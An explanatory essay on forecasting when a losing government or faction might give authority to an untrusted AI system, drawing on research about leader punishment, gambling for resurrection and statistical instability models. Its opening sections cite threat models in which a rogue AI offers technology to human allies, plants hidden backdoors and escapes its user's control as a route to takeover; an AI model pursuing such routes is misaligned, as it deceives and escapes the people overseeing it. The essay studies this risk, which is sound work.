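# Forecasting when a desperate government or faction might turn to an untrusted AI

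## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

A government or faction close to defeat may one day have access to an AI system that could win the conflict for it but might not obey it afterwards. Its leaders might have built the system, stolen it, or received an offer from the system itself. If they expect prison or death if they lose, they have reason to take a risk that a secure government would refuse. Political scientists have spent decades forecasting civil wars, coups and other upheavals, and military analysts have tried to identify the point at which an army stops fighting. Could their methods give early warning that a government or faction will turn to such a system?

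Writers on AI risk have raised the danger for some years, usually as one item in a longer list. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) suggests that rogue AIs, meaning systems that pursue goals against human interests, could strengthen human allies in return for protection and resources. A rogue AI could leave hidden ways into the technology it developed for these allies, much as the programmer Ken Thompson once gave himself secret access to computers running Unix. Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-run risks of AI, includes offers of technology to collaborating countries among the routes to an AI takeover he describes in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*.

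Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that automated nuclear decision-making might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Several nations have given assurances that seem to rule this out, but Rendall and his co-authors doubt that every nuclear power would keep to them, and they cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision to launch. That precedent shows at most that a nuclear power was ready to automate part of a very grave decision, and the dead hand had no aims of its own. The rest of their argument is conjecture about what cornered leaders could do.

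### Desperation, untrusted AI and enlistment

From here on, "desperation" means a leader's or faction's belief that the present course will end in ruin for them personally, so that a further loss would leave them little worse off. A president who expects to face a firing squad may be desperate even while his troops hold most of the country. But a prime minister who is certain she will lose the next election and retire safely is not desperate, however badly her party is doing.

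An untrusted AI is a capable AI system whose user has no good reason to rely on its aims and obedience. The term describes the user's evidence, so an untrusted AI might turn out to be perfectly loyal. A user can also distrust an AI without having a theory about hidden goals. Rendall and colleagues cite extensive evidence that clever adversaries can manipulate frontier AI systems, which would be reason enough for a general to hesitate.

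Enlistment means giving such a system real authority or resources (weapons, networks, money, command) to beat a rival. A general staff that lets an unverified system choose targets and fire on them has enlisted it, but a ministry that uses a chatbot to draft press releases has not. Political scientists call this kind of choice "gambling for resurrection", in which someone takes a risky course with poor average results because only a win would save them.

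### Four links

For desperation to end in enlistment, four things have to be true together.

1. The actor is losing.
2. Its leaders know it and fear the consequences.
3. A capable AI system is within reach.
4. They choose to use it.

Forecasts of instability and of military collapse help estimate whether the actor is losing, but only roughly. Models of instability forecast events such as the onset of a civil war (its start in a country where none was under way), and a government can enter a civil war with every advantage. Battlefield data are a more direct measure because they record losses and retreats, but they exist only where there is already a war.

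These forecasts give indirect evidence of what leaders know and fear. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward, 2014), a forecasting study for the US-funded Political Instability Task Force, draws on work by the political scientist Hein Goemans. He found that leaders who lose foreign wars are more likely to be removed irregularly, meaning against the state's own rules, by coup, revolt or foreign force. On his account, leaders know this and act to secure their survival, so leaders who are losing should often be afraid. But a leader can also be losing without knowing it. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that a clandestine cyberattack may have crippled one side before a confrontation without its knowledge. Two states could then go to war, each believing it has a good chance of winning, and the one that was losing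 would not be desperate, at least for a while.

The data ordinarily used to forecast instability don't cover whether a government or faction could get access to a capable AI. Beger and colleagues assembled about 200 candidate variables, including income per head, regime type, ethnic power relations and monthly counts of protests. Of those they name, the closest to AI is the number of broadband subscribers. Forecasters could add better measures, but Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of AI capability as imprecise and often wrong, and a faction with a stolen system would be unlikely to disclose it.

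Leaders facing defeat can also surrender, bargain, flee abroad or look for a foreign patron instead of turning to an untrusted AI, so forecasting defeat is not enough to predict which option they will prefer.

### How to read a forecast

Most of the models discussed later work with country-years. A country-year is one country observed in one year, so fifty countries followed for twenty years make 1,000 of them. Suppose that in an invented set of 1,000 country-years a civil war begins in 20. The base rate, which is how often the event happens across all cases before anyone consults a model, is 2%. Now suppose that a model flags some of the cases in advance, with these results:

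| | War began | No war began | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 196 | 212 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 784 | 788 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The hit rate, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of real events that the model flagged, which was 16 out of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged cases in which the event then happened, which was 16 out of 212, or about 7.5%. Both figures describe the same model on the same data, so a newspaper could truthfully report either that the model flagged four in five civil wars or that more than nine in ten of its warnings were false alarms.

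The warnings are still useful. A flag raises the estimated chance of war from 2% to 7.5%, while the absence of a flag lowers it to about 0.5% (4 out of 788).

Overall accuracy, the share of all cases that a model classifies correctly, is a bad guide here. The invented model gets 800 cases right and so is 80% accurate, but a model that never warned of anything would get 980 right and be 98% accurate. Beger and colleagues call this the accuracy paradox. The US National Weather Service (NWS) gives a real example in *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*. In 1884, Lieutenant John Finley of the Army Signal Corps issued 2,803 forecasts, 100 of which called for tornadoes, and claimed that his forecasts were between 95.6% and 98.6% accurate. He would have scored 98.2% if he had forecast "no tornadoes" every time.

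The table also depends on a cut-off that it doesn't show. Models of this sort usually give each case a score, and an analyst chooses how high a score must be to count as a warning. A lower cut-off catches more wars but raises more false alarms. To compare models without choosing a cut-off, forecasters use the AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random event case above a random non-event case. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

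The invented model has only two scores, flagged and not flagged, so its AUC is easy to work out by hand. If we randomly draw one of the 20 war cases and one of the 980 quiet cases, the war case is flagged with probability 0.8 and the quiet case is not flagged with probability 0.8. The model therefore ranks the pair correctly 64% of the time. It ranks the pair backwards 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). The remaining 32% are ties, which by convention count as half, so the AUC is 0.64 + 0.16, or 0.80.

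That calculation did not use the base rate. If wars began in 200 of the 1,000 cases instead of 20, and the model's error rates stayed the same, it would flag 160 wars and 160 quiet cases. Its precision would rise to 50%, but its AUC would still be 0.80. If wars began in only two cases, precision would fall below 1%, and the AUC would still be 0.80.

Statisticians disagree about whether this is a merit. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* treats it as one, because guessing scores 0.5 whatever the base rate, so every model has the same baseline. (The curve plots the hit rate against the share of quiet cases flagged, at every cut-off, and the AUC is the area under it.) Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warn that such curves can mislead readers when events are rare, because readers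 misjudge what a low rate of false alarms implies. Flagging a fifth of quiet cases means 196 false alarms, though a fifth may sound tolerable. The two positions are compatible, because AUC measures how well a model sorts cases, while precision measures how far to believe a particular alarm. An official who receives a warning about one particular government therefore needs to know the precision.

The lowest acceptable precision depends on the costs of conflict and intervention. In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, Mueller and Rauh (2021) imagine a policymaker who wants to minimise the two combined. The cut-off for acting should be lower when a missed war costs more, and higher when interventions are less effective, because acting on a doubtful case is then less likely to repay the expense. With the invented model, a government that acted on every flag would act 212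 times to reach 16 wars, or about 13 times per war. If its action prevented war half the time, it would need more than 26 interventions per war averted. That could be very good value if each intervention is a discreet inquiry by an embassy, but absurd if each is a peacekeeping force.

Warnings can also do harm. In 1887 General William B. Hazen ended the army's tornado forecasts because he believed they would eventually do more harm than the tornadoes. A public warning that a government is about to fall might do similar harm if it persuaded the government's soldiers to leave.

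### Which countries, and which month

Forecasters distinguish structural risk, which is about which countries are in danger over a period of years, from timing, which is about the month in which something happens. In *Toward a Structural Understanding of Coup Risk*, Belkin and Schofer (2003) compare this to the difference between high cholesterol, which raises a person's long-run risk of a heart attack, and jogging or a stressful event, which may set off a particular one. A weak civil society, a regime with little legitimacy or a history of coups is like high cholesterol, and changes slowly. An officer's personal grievance can arise overnight, but they argue that it will not produce a coup in a country without such underlying weaknesses.

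Structural risk can stay high for decades without an event. When Belkin and Schofer wrote, neither France nor Syria had seen a successful coup for more than thirty years. Specialists would still have put the risk much higher in Syria, whose rulers controlled the army through patronage, rival forces that watched each other, and the promotion of loyal ethnic groups. A forecaster who predicted a Syrian coup every year would have been wrong for three decades. But the risk may have been high throughout that period, and the regime's precautions may have prevented a coup.

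Beger and colleagues build the distinction into their model. One part estimates whether a country is at risk at all (the "if"), and another estimates the time until the event (the "when"). They use slow-changing variables such as wealth and regime type mainly for the "if", and monthly counts of protests or of quarrels inside the government for the "when".

Timing is harder to forecast than which countries are at risk. Croicu and von der Maase (2025), in *From Newswire to Nexus*, judge that models built on social and economic conditions are good at identifying countries at risk but poor at predicting when conflict will come. Models built on past violence are better at following a war already under way, but they are little help in predicting new ones. Students at the London School of Economics write in *What Predicts a Coup* that an analyst can measure the conditions that raise the risk of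 a coup, but not its exact timing.

Part of the difficulty is that shorter periods lower the base rate. Dividing the 1,000 invented country-years into months gives 12,000 cases but still only 20 wars, so the base rate falls from 2% to about 0.17%. (The irregular leadership changes that Beger and colleagues study have almost exactly this monthly rate.) A model that still caught 80% of onsets and flagged 20% of months without one would be right about once in 150 alarms.

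A country's risk of conflict depends heavily on how recently it had one. Mueller and Rauh count any month with a death from armed conflict as conflict, and find that the risk of a new outbreak is close to 40% just after the previous one ends. In countries with more than ten years of peace, it is around 0.2% a month. Almost 90% of outbreaks come within two years of earlier violence. A forecaster can therefore correctly predict many outbreaks by naming countries that have only just stopped fighting, but most policymakers could do that unaided. Mueller and Rauh use the term "hard problem" only for outbreaks in countries without a recent history of violence.

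Finally, a warning has to arrive in time. Lead time is the interval between a warning and the event, and a hit rate doesn't measure it. If a model flags a country on 1 January for the coming year, a war that starts on 3 January and one that starts on 20 December both count as hits, although the first left two days to act and the second nearly twelve months. Slow data shorten the interval further. Beger and colleagues produced their forecast for April to September 2014 in early May, about five weeks into that period. Croicu and von der Maase note that even the earliest usable records of conflict events, which people compile by hand from news reports, come out at least a few weeks after the events. A leader might decide whether to hand his army's networks to an AI in less time than that.

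## Theory: why leaders who are losing accept long odds

A government and the people it governs can want different things from a failing war. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, treat a head of state as an agent whom the citizens have hired but can't properly supervise. Supervision is hardest in foreign interventions, because he usually knows much more than they do about the chances of success. They also have to guess whether he is adventurous or timid. Citizens can threaten to remove him if things go wrong, but that threat gives some leaders a reason to take risks.

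Suppose a president is losing a war and expects to be out of office in three months if he makes peace. If he escalates, he has a one-in-ten chance of a victory that would keep him in power for five more years, and a nine-in-ten chance of losing office at once. On average, escalating gives him six more months in office, twice what peace offers. A president who expected five more years in office after making peace would be foolish to take the same gamble, although the war would harm the country just as much in either case.

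In *Peace through Insecurity*, Chiozza and Goemans describe the first president's punishment as truncated, because he can't lose more time in office than he had left. He doesn't have to enjoy risk to gamble, though laboratory experiments suggest that many people accept more risk when they face losses. But gambling makes sense for him only if victory would improve his prospects.

Chiozza and Goemans tested this reasoning using yearly records for 1,505 leaders from 162 countries between 1919 and 1992. They estimated two effects together, because insecure leaders might start crises and crises might also make leaders insecure. Contrary to the theory, leaders became less likely to start an international crisis as their risk of losing office rose. A higher risk of a crisis also made them more likely to lose office. Goemans (2008) adds in *Which Way Out?* that he and Chiozza found no significant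 gain in time in office from winning. Winston Churchill and George H. W. Bush, for example, both lost elections after winning wars.

That finding is serious evidence against the simplest version of the theory, in which any leader who expects to lose office has a reason to gamble. It matters less for a leader already at war, because Chiozza and Goemans studied who starts crises, not who refuses to end a war. They also counted a prime minister's lost election and a dictator's overthrow as the same kind of event.

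### What happens to leaders after they fall

Goemans argues that political scientists had paid too little attention to how leaders lose office. Some leave under the country's normal rules, through elections, term limits or resignation, and others leave irregularly. About 8% of the leaders in his data who left regularly then suffered exile, jail or death, compared with 80% of those who left irregularly. He thinks this is because the organisers of a successful coup have good reason to stop the old leader from coming back.

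Two leaders can therefore be equally likely to lose power but face very different risks of exile, jail or death. If each has a 50% chance of falling this year and these rates apply, that risk is about 4% for a leader who would fall by election and about 40% for one who would fall by coup.

Goemans finds that international conflict barely changes a leader's risk of regular removal but significantly changes the risk of irregular removal. He concludes that starting a conflict to stay in power makes sense only for leaders who fear being overthrown. This may explain why the earlier test failed, since a sample that mixes these leaders with others could hide their behaviour. But he proposed this explanation after the simpler theory had already done badly, so it needs testing on new cases.

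Leaders who fear a coup can also gain from a war before anyone has won it. Goemans describes how Idi Amin, the ruler of Uganda, lost control of parts of his army in 1978. Some of the mutineers fled into Tanzania, and Amin started a war by sending troops after them. When Tanzanian forces retook the area, they found the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers where there had been no fighting. Their commanders concluded that Amin's men had executed mutineers and left the bodies to look like battle casualties. The war gave Amin an opportunity to get rid of soldiers who might have overthrown him, but Tanzania won and he fled abroad.

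Goemans explained the importance of punishment in an earlier book, *War and Punishment* (2000), which is largely about the First World War. He argued that German and Russian leaders fought on even though they knew they were losing. He thought they did so because of what they expected to happen to them after losing office, rather than the risk of losing office itself. Germany's submarine campaign of 1917 is the best-known gamble of that war.

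His explanation depends on the type of regime. A democratic leader who accepts a moderate defeat may lose office but can expect to remain safe, so she has reason to leave a losing war quickly, before it angers the public further. A full dictator can often suppress the opposition after a moderate defeat and keep his position. He also has reason to stop fighting, because a longer and worse defeat would help his internal enemies overthrow him.

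The leaders of mixed regimes, which Goemans also calls semi-repressive, are in a worse position. Several groups in these regimes compete for power, but much of the population is shut out. The leaders have excluded and repressed enough people to make dangerous enemies, but they can't control those enemies as thoroughly as a full dictator can. Even after a moderate defeat, they may be overthrown and then exiled, imprisoned or killed, and a catastrophic defeat would hardly be worse for them. So they see little extra personal risk in fighting on, and some chance that the war will turn in their favor.

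The most repressive government in a war therefore isn't necessarily the most likely to gamble, so ranking governments by brutality is a poor way to predict which one will. But Germany and Russia are only two cases from the same war, so they can't establish a rule for all semi-repressive regimes.

Debs and Goemans (2010), in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, formalize this idea in a model of bargaining. A leader is more willing to make concessions when the outcome has less effect on his hold on office, and when losing office has milder consequences. The two effects multiply. Suppose a concession raises a leader's chance of losing office by 20 percentage points. If losing office means a comfortable retirement, a loss of 10 units, his expected loss from the concession is 2 units. If it means execution, a loss of 100 units, his expected loss is 20, and he will hold out for much better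 terms.

Debs and Goemans report that the model predicts involvement in war among different kinds of nondemocracy. They also use it to explain why democracies so rarely fight each other. A democratic leader's time in office depends relatively little on how a war ends, and she usually fares well after leaving, so she has less to lose by compromising.

### Leaders blamed for a war

Two leaders of the same regime can face different punishments for the same defeat. In *Peace at What Price?*, Croco (2015) calls leaders culpable if people can credibly link them to the decision to go to war, as opposed to having inherited the war. Using statistical analysis and case studies, she finds that culpable leaders are significantly more likely to be punished at home if they fail to win. A new president can withdraw and blame the war on her predecessor, who could not have withdrawn without admitting that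 the war was a mistake.

*Leader Incentives and the Termination of Civil War* (Prorok 2013) applies this to civil wars and includes rebel leaders, for whom no comparable data existed. Prorok took a random sample of 102 pairings of a government and a rebel group between 1980 and 2010, with 286 government leaders and 193 rebel leaders, 479 in all. She counts leaders as culpable if they were in charge when the war began, along with most successors from the first leader's family, party or inner circle. She does not count successors to a strongman who had made all the decisions himself.

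Prorok then looked at what happened to the leaders. Her estimates of the chance that a leader suffers punishment because of the war are as follows:

| How the war was going | Leader not culpable | Culpable leader |
|---|---|---|
| Setbacks | 38% | 79% |
| Little change | 25% | 51% |
| Progress | 15% | 22% |

The gap in the bottom row is small enough to be due to chance. Culpable leaders who are winning have little more to fear than other leaders, but culpable leaders who are losing are about twice as likely to suffer for it as leaders who inherited the war.

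Punishment includes death, prison, exile, losing office, and seeing most of one's followers leave for a rival faction. Loss of office alone was the most common kind. For example, Prorok counts the 2001 resignation of Nepal's prime minister, Girija Prasad Koirala, after he admitted failing to defeat an insurgency. That was a political failure rather than personal ruin, so the 79% overstates how many losing leaders had reason to be desperate in the sense used here.

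The length and outcomes of the wars were consistent with the theory. When neither side had a culpable leader, the estimated chance that a war would end in a given year was 14.3%. It was 7.3% with one culpable leader and 4.8% with two. If those rates stayed constant, a war would last about seven years on average with no culpable leader and 21 with two. Among leaders in power when a war ended, culpable ones had a 15% chance of conceding a central aim, against 61% for the others. They had a 68% chance of finishing with either a clear victory or total defeat, against 19% for the others.

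Fighting on didn't help every leader who tried it. Prorok found that culpable leaders achieved favourable outcomes more often than leaders who had inherited the war when the two sides were evenly matched, but found no significant difference among leaders of the weaker side. The leaders with the most reason to gamble were often those with the least chance of winning by ordinary means, and they might be the most interested in anything that appeared to improve their odds.

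These results deserve some caution. Only 49 of the 1,038 yearly records, about 5%, had no culpable leader on either side, so the 14.3% figure comes from a small group of unusual wars. Culpable leaders also differ from their successors in other ways. For example, a man who founded a rebel movement may refuse to compromise because he believes in the cause, and his followers may later punish him for refusing. Prorok matched similar cases and tried other definitions to guard against such problems, and her main results held up. But culpability isn't randomly assigned, so other differences between leaders could still affect the results.

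She also describes a trap that is particularly severe in civil wars. If a leader has strong personal reasons to keep fighting, his opponents can't trust him to keep a peace agreement, so they would rather remove him. He knows this, and becomes even less willing to disarm. Jonas Savimbi, who led the Angolan rebel movement UNITA, refused a government post under a peace deal in the 1990s. He stayed away from the capital because he feared his enemies would kill or imprison him there. Two agreements failed, in part for this reason, and Angola went back to war each time.

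Prorok thought in 2013 that threats to prosecute Bashar al-Assad, who was then fighting a civil war in Syria, made him less likely to accept a compromise. Assad held out for eleven more years and then fled to Russia when his army collapsed. A leader may refuse every settlement and still flee to safety when he is about to be defeated, if he can.

### A formula for the choice

The same reasoning can be applied to a leader who is thinking of enlisting an untrusted AI. Let W be the value to him of winning, S the value of settling and L the value of losing. Let C be the value to him of an AI catastrophe, in which the system escapes his control with disastrous results. He believes that with the AI's help he has a chance p of winning and a chance q of catastrophe. Otherwise he loses in the ordinary way, which has a chance of 1 − p − q. He does better by gambling if:

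pW + qC + (1 − p − q)L > S

Suppose winning is worth 1 to a losing leader, settling 0.2 and losing 0. He thinks the AI has a 30% chance of winning the war for him and a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the catastrophe would be no worse for him than losing, its value to him, C, is also 0. The gamble is then worth 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, more than the 0.2 he gets by settling, so he takes it.

Now suppose that he has more to lose, and C is −1. The gamble is worth 0.3 − 0.5, or −0.2, so he refuses, although neither the AI's danger nor his estimate of it has changed. With these numbers he changes his mind when C is −0.2, so even a modest stake in avoiding catastrophe would stop him.

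When C equals L, the left side of the formula becomes pW + (1 − p)L, and q disappears. The leader would make the same choice whether his advisers put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or 70%, as long as the chance of winning stayed at 30%. Better evidence that an AI is dangerous would deter most governments, but it would deter this leader only if it also convinced him that the AI was less likely to help him win. A catastrophe would still harm everyone else, and for them it could be far worse than his defeat.

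A leader who dreads defeat may still prefer to settle. Suppose that losing means a firing squad, so that L is −1, and that a catastrophe is no worse than that. The gamble is then worth 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4. If he can settle and retire safely, with S still at 0.2, he will settle. But if a settlement would put him in prison, and S is −0.6, he will gamble. His choice depends on how much better settling is than losing, and in Goemans's account that difference is small for semi-repressive leaders.

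This gives outsiders another way to influence the decision. In the first example, an offer of secure exile that raised S from 0.2 to 0.35 would stop the leader from gambling, even if the AI were no safer. The leader would have to believe the offer, and Prorok's account of Savimbi suggests that this is the hard part.

The formula compares only two options, and a leader will usually have others. If he thinks his own forces have a 35% chance of winning, and the other values are as in the first example, he has no reason to turn to an AI that offers him a 30% chance. But if he thinks his own forces have a 5% chance, the AI looks much better. He will therefore turn to it only if he is in serious trouble and believes it could get him out.

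Setting C equal to L is also a strong assumption. It fits a leader who cares only about his own fate or thinks his rival's victory would destroy everything he values. But many leaders have children, or lead a movement they expect to outlive them, so they have something left to lose even if they are sure to die. Nobody has measured these values for a real leader, so the formula can show which changes would make a gamble more attractive, but not how likely a particular leader is to take it.

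### Why defeat alone is a poor sign

Many autocrats have survived military disaster. An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, collects examples to argue that Vladimir Putin could survive failure in Ukraine. Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt suffered a humiliating defeat by Israel in 1967 and was still in office when he died three years later. Omar al-Bashir ruled Sudan for 14 years after his war in the south failed. Saddam Hussein survived a ruinous war with Iran and his rout in Kuwait in 1991. An American diplomat who specialised in the Middle East predicted at the time that Iraqis would soon kill him unless some country gave him refuge, but he stayed in power for another 12 years.

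The essay gives several reasons why autocrats survive failed wars. They tend to start risky wars when they are already secure. Members of their security services would fall with them, and they often have no obvious replacement. A failed war abroad may also affect few people at home.

Other autocrats, including Yahya Khan of Pakistan and Leopoldo Galtieri of Argentina, had to resign after losing wars. The essay uses chosen cases and gives no count of how many defeated autocrats kept power, so it can't provide a base rate. One of its survivors, Tsar Nicholas II, kept his throne after losing to Japan in 1905 but lost it in 1917, during another war that was going badly.

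These cases don't refute Goemans, who expected leaders who lose an international war either to fall irregularly or to stay in office, and whose account allows a full dictator to survive a moderate defeat. But they do mean that a forecaster can't treat a lost war as evidence that a leader is desperate. Where the war is fought probably matters too. Most of the Cato Institute's examples come from wars against other states, and Prorok notes that the enemy seldom punishes leaders in such wars. In a civil war, the enemy wants to govern the same country, or part of it, and can often reach the leader, so a losing rebel commander has more to fear than a dictator whose expedition abroad has failed. In Prorok's data, over half of rebel leaders suffered some punishment because of the war, compared with about a third of government leaders.

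Survival also doesn't show that a leader felt safe at the time. Saddam may have expected to die in the spring of 1991. His decisions depended on what he believed then, and outsiders learn little about that from his survival.

A leader's beliefs may also be badly wrong. *Rulers and Generals* presents a formal model in which rulers judge their generals' competence from the results of battles. Autocrats can't promise a dismissed general a comfortable retirement, partly because they fear he might join a coup. In some of the model's outcomes, generals who expect severe punishment for losing their commands ignore what they know about the war when they choose their tactics. A ruler can then learn little about the war from their choices. He may think he is winning until very late, even though an analyst with good satellite pictures could see that he is not.

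Errors about the AI could be just as important. In the first example above, the leader gambles if he believes p is more than 0.2. An engineer who is afraid to disappoint him might say 0.3 when the truth is 0.03. The leader would then enlist a system that was very unlikely to save him, while a forecaster who had worked out the true odds would have expected him to refuse.

Finally, the formula describes one leader's choice, but a leader needs others to carry it out. Subordinates place their own values on settling and losing. A colonel whom the other side would pardon has much less reason to risk a catastrophe than a president whom it would hang. UNITA's remaining leaders made peace after government troops killed Savimbi, who had kept the war going for years after his prospects had faded. His followers evidently had options that he either lacked or would not accept.

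This brake has limits. An offensive needs thousands of soldiers to obey, but a few technicians might be enough to give an AI control of a network. Subordinates may also be more desperate than their leader. Goemans points out that armed forces are often reorganised after a defeat, which threatens the careers of officers who performed badly. He suggests some of them may launch a coup as their own gamble for resurrection. A faction within the army could likewise turn to an AI without the leader's consent.

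### Observable signs

If punishment matters more than defeat, an analyst should look for signs of what will happen to particular people if they lose or settle. Some of these signs are in the public record, and others are hard to see.

| Sign | Reason to expect a gamble | How quickly it can change |
|---|---|---|
| The leader began the war or belonged to the circle that did | He can't blame it on someone else | Only when the leader changes |
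| Previous leaders ended up dead, in prison or in exile | He can expect the same | Over years |
| The regime is semi-repressive | Even a moderate defeat may bring severe punishment | Over years |
| The enemy could reach the leader in person | Losing the war could cost him his life | Over weeks or months |
| His forces have suffered serious setbacks | Punishment is more likely and closer | Over days or weeks |
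| Courts indict him, or a promised refuge disappears | Settling is now little better than losing | Overnight |
| He rejects terms that would leave his followers better off | His interests differ from theirs | Overnight |
| He purges officers or sends suspect units to the front | He fears a coup | Overnight |

The signs that change slowly help identify which leaders would be dangerous if they began to lose. The signs that can change overnight are more useful for timing but more ambiguous. A leader may turn down generous terms because he is desperate or because he thinks he is about to win. He may purge his officers because he fears a coup this month, or as a routine he repeats every few years.

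Several signs together are more informative than one. A leader who started the war, has lost ground for a year and has just lost the refuge he was promised is much more likely to be desperate than one who has only lost a battle. If he also refuses to travel anywhere his rivals control, as Savimbi did, he probably fears for his life. Moving his family and money abroad suggests that he doesn't expect to win, but it may also mean that he has somewhere to go, which would give him less reason to gamble.

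## Statistical models of political instability

An intelligence agency may be able to watch a few leaders closely enough to notice when one sends his family abroad. It can't do this everywhere, so forecasters have also looked for warning signs in public statistics, which exist for almost every country.

The best-known attempt to forecast political instability statistically began in 1994, when the US government set up the State Failure Task Force at the urging of Vice President Al Gore. According to *Improving Forecasts of State Failure* (King and Zeng, 2001), the first independent evaluation of its work, academics led the Task Force as consultants to the CIA. Its job was to search decades of unclassified data for conditions that precede state failure, the collapse of a central government's power to impose order. It later became the Political Instability Task Force. *A Global Model for Forecasting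 Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) presents its most influential model, designed to identify two years ahead which stable countries would become unstable.

### What the Task Force counted as instability

Civil wars counted as instability if they killed at least 1,000 people in total and at least 100 a year. Genocides and politicides (mass killings of political opponents) also counted. The remaining category, "adverse regime change", covered the collapse of central authority, radical revolutions and sharp turns away from democracy. Such a turn usually meant a fall of at least six points within three years on Polity, a 21-point scale from autocracy to democracy. Somalia's collapse, the Iranian revolution and the break-up of the Soviet Union counted, but peaceful transitions to democracy did not.

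These events often overlap or follow one another, so Goldstone and colleagues merged any that came less than five years apart into a single episode. They found 141 episodes between 1955 and 2003. An episode began in 1.9% of the about 7,500 country-years in the data.

Besides Rwanda and Cambodia, the list includes the United Kingdom from 1971, during the conflict in Northern Ireland, and France in 1958, when the Fourth Republic fell. No British prime minister expected to be executed over Northern Ireland, so an onset of instability in these data is a poor proxy for a desperate leader.

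The list also leaves out some events that could make a leader desperate. A war against another state doesn't count in itself, so a government that is losing one can still appear stable. Not every coup counts either. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Data Page* distinguishes adverse regime changes from "autocratic coups", in which one authoritarian ruler replaces another. The type of regime stays the same after such a coup, even though the old ruler may be dead or in prison.

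### Building the 2010 model

Because onsets are so rare, the Task Force borrowed the case-control method from medicine, where researchers compare people who have a rare disease with similar people who don't. Goldstone and colleagues had usable data for 117 onsets. They matched each with three country-years from the same region and year, chosen at random from countries that stayed stable, for a total of 351 controls.

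Suppose a country in sub-Saharan Africa became unstable in 1969. The researchers would draw three others from the region that had been stable at least from 1965 to 1971, and compare all four as they were in 1967. Without this matching, the model might have shown little more than that African countries were less stable than European ones. The researchers repeated the draw three times and got nearly the same results each time.

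They then tested a large number of variables and kept the four that best separated the onsets from the controls:

- the type of regime
- infant mortality, relative to the world average
- whether at least four neighbouring countries had major armed conflicts
- whether the state discriminated heavily against a minority.

Inflation, inequality, ethnic diversity, oil exports, corruption, the size of the army and a leader's years in office added nothing useful to these four variables. The four-variable model classified about 82% of cases correctly, compared with about 71% of the same cases for an earlier model by James Fearon and David Laitin, which relied on factors such as income, population and mountainous terrain.

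Regime type was the strongest of the four predictors. Goldstone and colleagues classified regimes by how openly people could compete for the top office and how freely they could take part in politics. The table gives the odds of instability for each type compared with a full autocracy, other things being equal.

| Regime type | Description | Odds compared with full autocracy | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
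| Full autocracy | No real contest for power and little political freedom, as in China, North Korea and Saudi Arabia | 1 | Reference |
| Full democracy | Free and fair elections and open participation, as in Costa Rica | 2.7 | 0.7–10.2 |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | Competitive elections, but with flaws in their fairness or in political participation | 6.2 | 2.2–17.8 |
| Partial autocracy | Either real elections with tight control of participation, or some participation without a real contest for the top office, as in Jordan | 6.4 | 2.5–16.0 |
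| Partial democracy with factionalism | Flawed democracy in which polarised blocs refuse to compromise, as in Thailand before its 2006 coup | 36.9 | 13.5–101 |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a full autocracy had a 0.5% chance of an onset, an otherwise identical partial democracy with factionalism would have about a 16% chance. The wide range in the last row means the true ratio is uncertain, but even the lower end of the range is high. The figure for full democracies could easily be due to chance.

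Having four or more neighbours in conflict multiplied the odds of instability by 22, though only 11 of the onsets happened in such countries. A country at the 75th percentile of the cases for infant mortality had 6.6 times the odds of one at the 25th percentile. State-led discrimination roughly doubled the odds of instability in general and tripled the odds of civil war.

The model used data from two years before each onset. When Goldstone and colleagues tried data from one year before, accuracy rose slightly, and with data from four years before, it fell only to about 75%. The model can therefore give people time to prepare, but it provides little information about when a crisis will start, because the conditions it measures look much the same four years before a crisis as one year before.

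### The test on 1995–2004

To find out how the model would have worked in practice, Goldstone and colleagues imagined an analyst using it from 1994 onwards. For each year from 1995 to 2004, they estimated the model's coefficients using only earlier data. They then ranked every eligible country by its risk two years ahead and treated the top fifth as predicted onsets. The results were:

| | Instability began | Country stayed stable | Total |
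|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth of risk | 18 | 233 | 251 |
| Other countries | 3 | 992 | 995 |
| Total | 21 | 1,225 | 1,246 |

The model flagged 18 of the 21 onsets, a hit rate of 86%, and correctly left 81% of the quiet country-years unflagged. But only 18 of the 251 flagged country-years had onsets, a precision of about 7%. The base rate was 21 out of 1,246 country-years, or 1.7%, so an onset was about four times as likely in a flagged country-year as in the sample overall. In an unflagged one, the chance was only 0.3%. There were 13 false alarms for every correct warning, and whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm a false alarm does.

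The highest scores were more informative. The top tenth of countries included about 125 country-years and 14 of the onsets, a precision of about 11%.

Some of the countries counted as false alarms became unstable later. Goldstone and colleagues estimate that almost half of the countries entering the top tenth have an onset of instability within five years, and nearly 70% within ten. These figures closely match a steady risk of 11% a year. So a government in this group faces a serious risk over a decade, but will probably avoid an onset in any given year.

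The test was also easier than a real forecast, because the imaginary analyst in 1994 already had the four variables and five regime types that Goldstone and colleagues had chosen using data up to 2003. Those data included 17 of the 21 onsets. The Task Force added the other four to its list later, so they are a fairer test. The model put three of them in the top fifth, which is encouraging, but four cases are too few to establish a hit rate.

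### Why 87% is not a country's risk

Goldstone and colleagues also report that 87% of country-years in the top tenth of risk had an onset two years later. This figure comes from the matched samples, which the researchers built so that one case in four was an onset (117 of 468). In the real world, fewer than one country-year in fifty had an onset, so a country with such a score does not have an 87% chance of becoming unstable.

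A rough correction for this lowers the share of onsets in the top tenth from 87% to about 26%. The top tenth of a sample contains about 47 cases, of which about 41 are onsets and six are quiet. The samples had three quiet cases for every onset, whereas the 1995–2004 data had about 58, so each quiet case in the sample represents about 19 in the world. The six quiet cases therefore represent about 115, and onsets make up 41 out of 156 cases.

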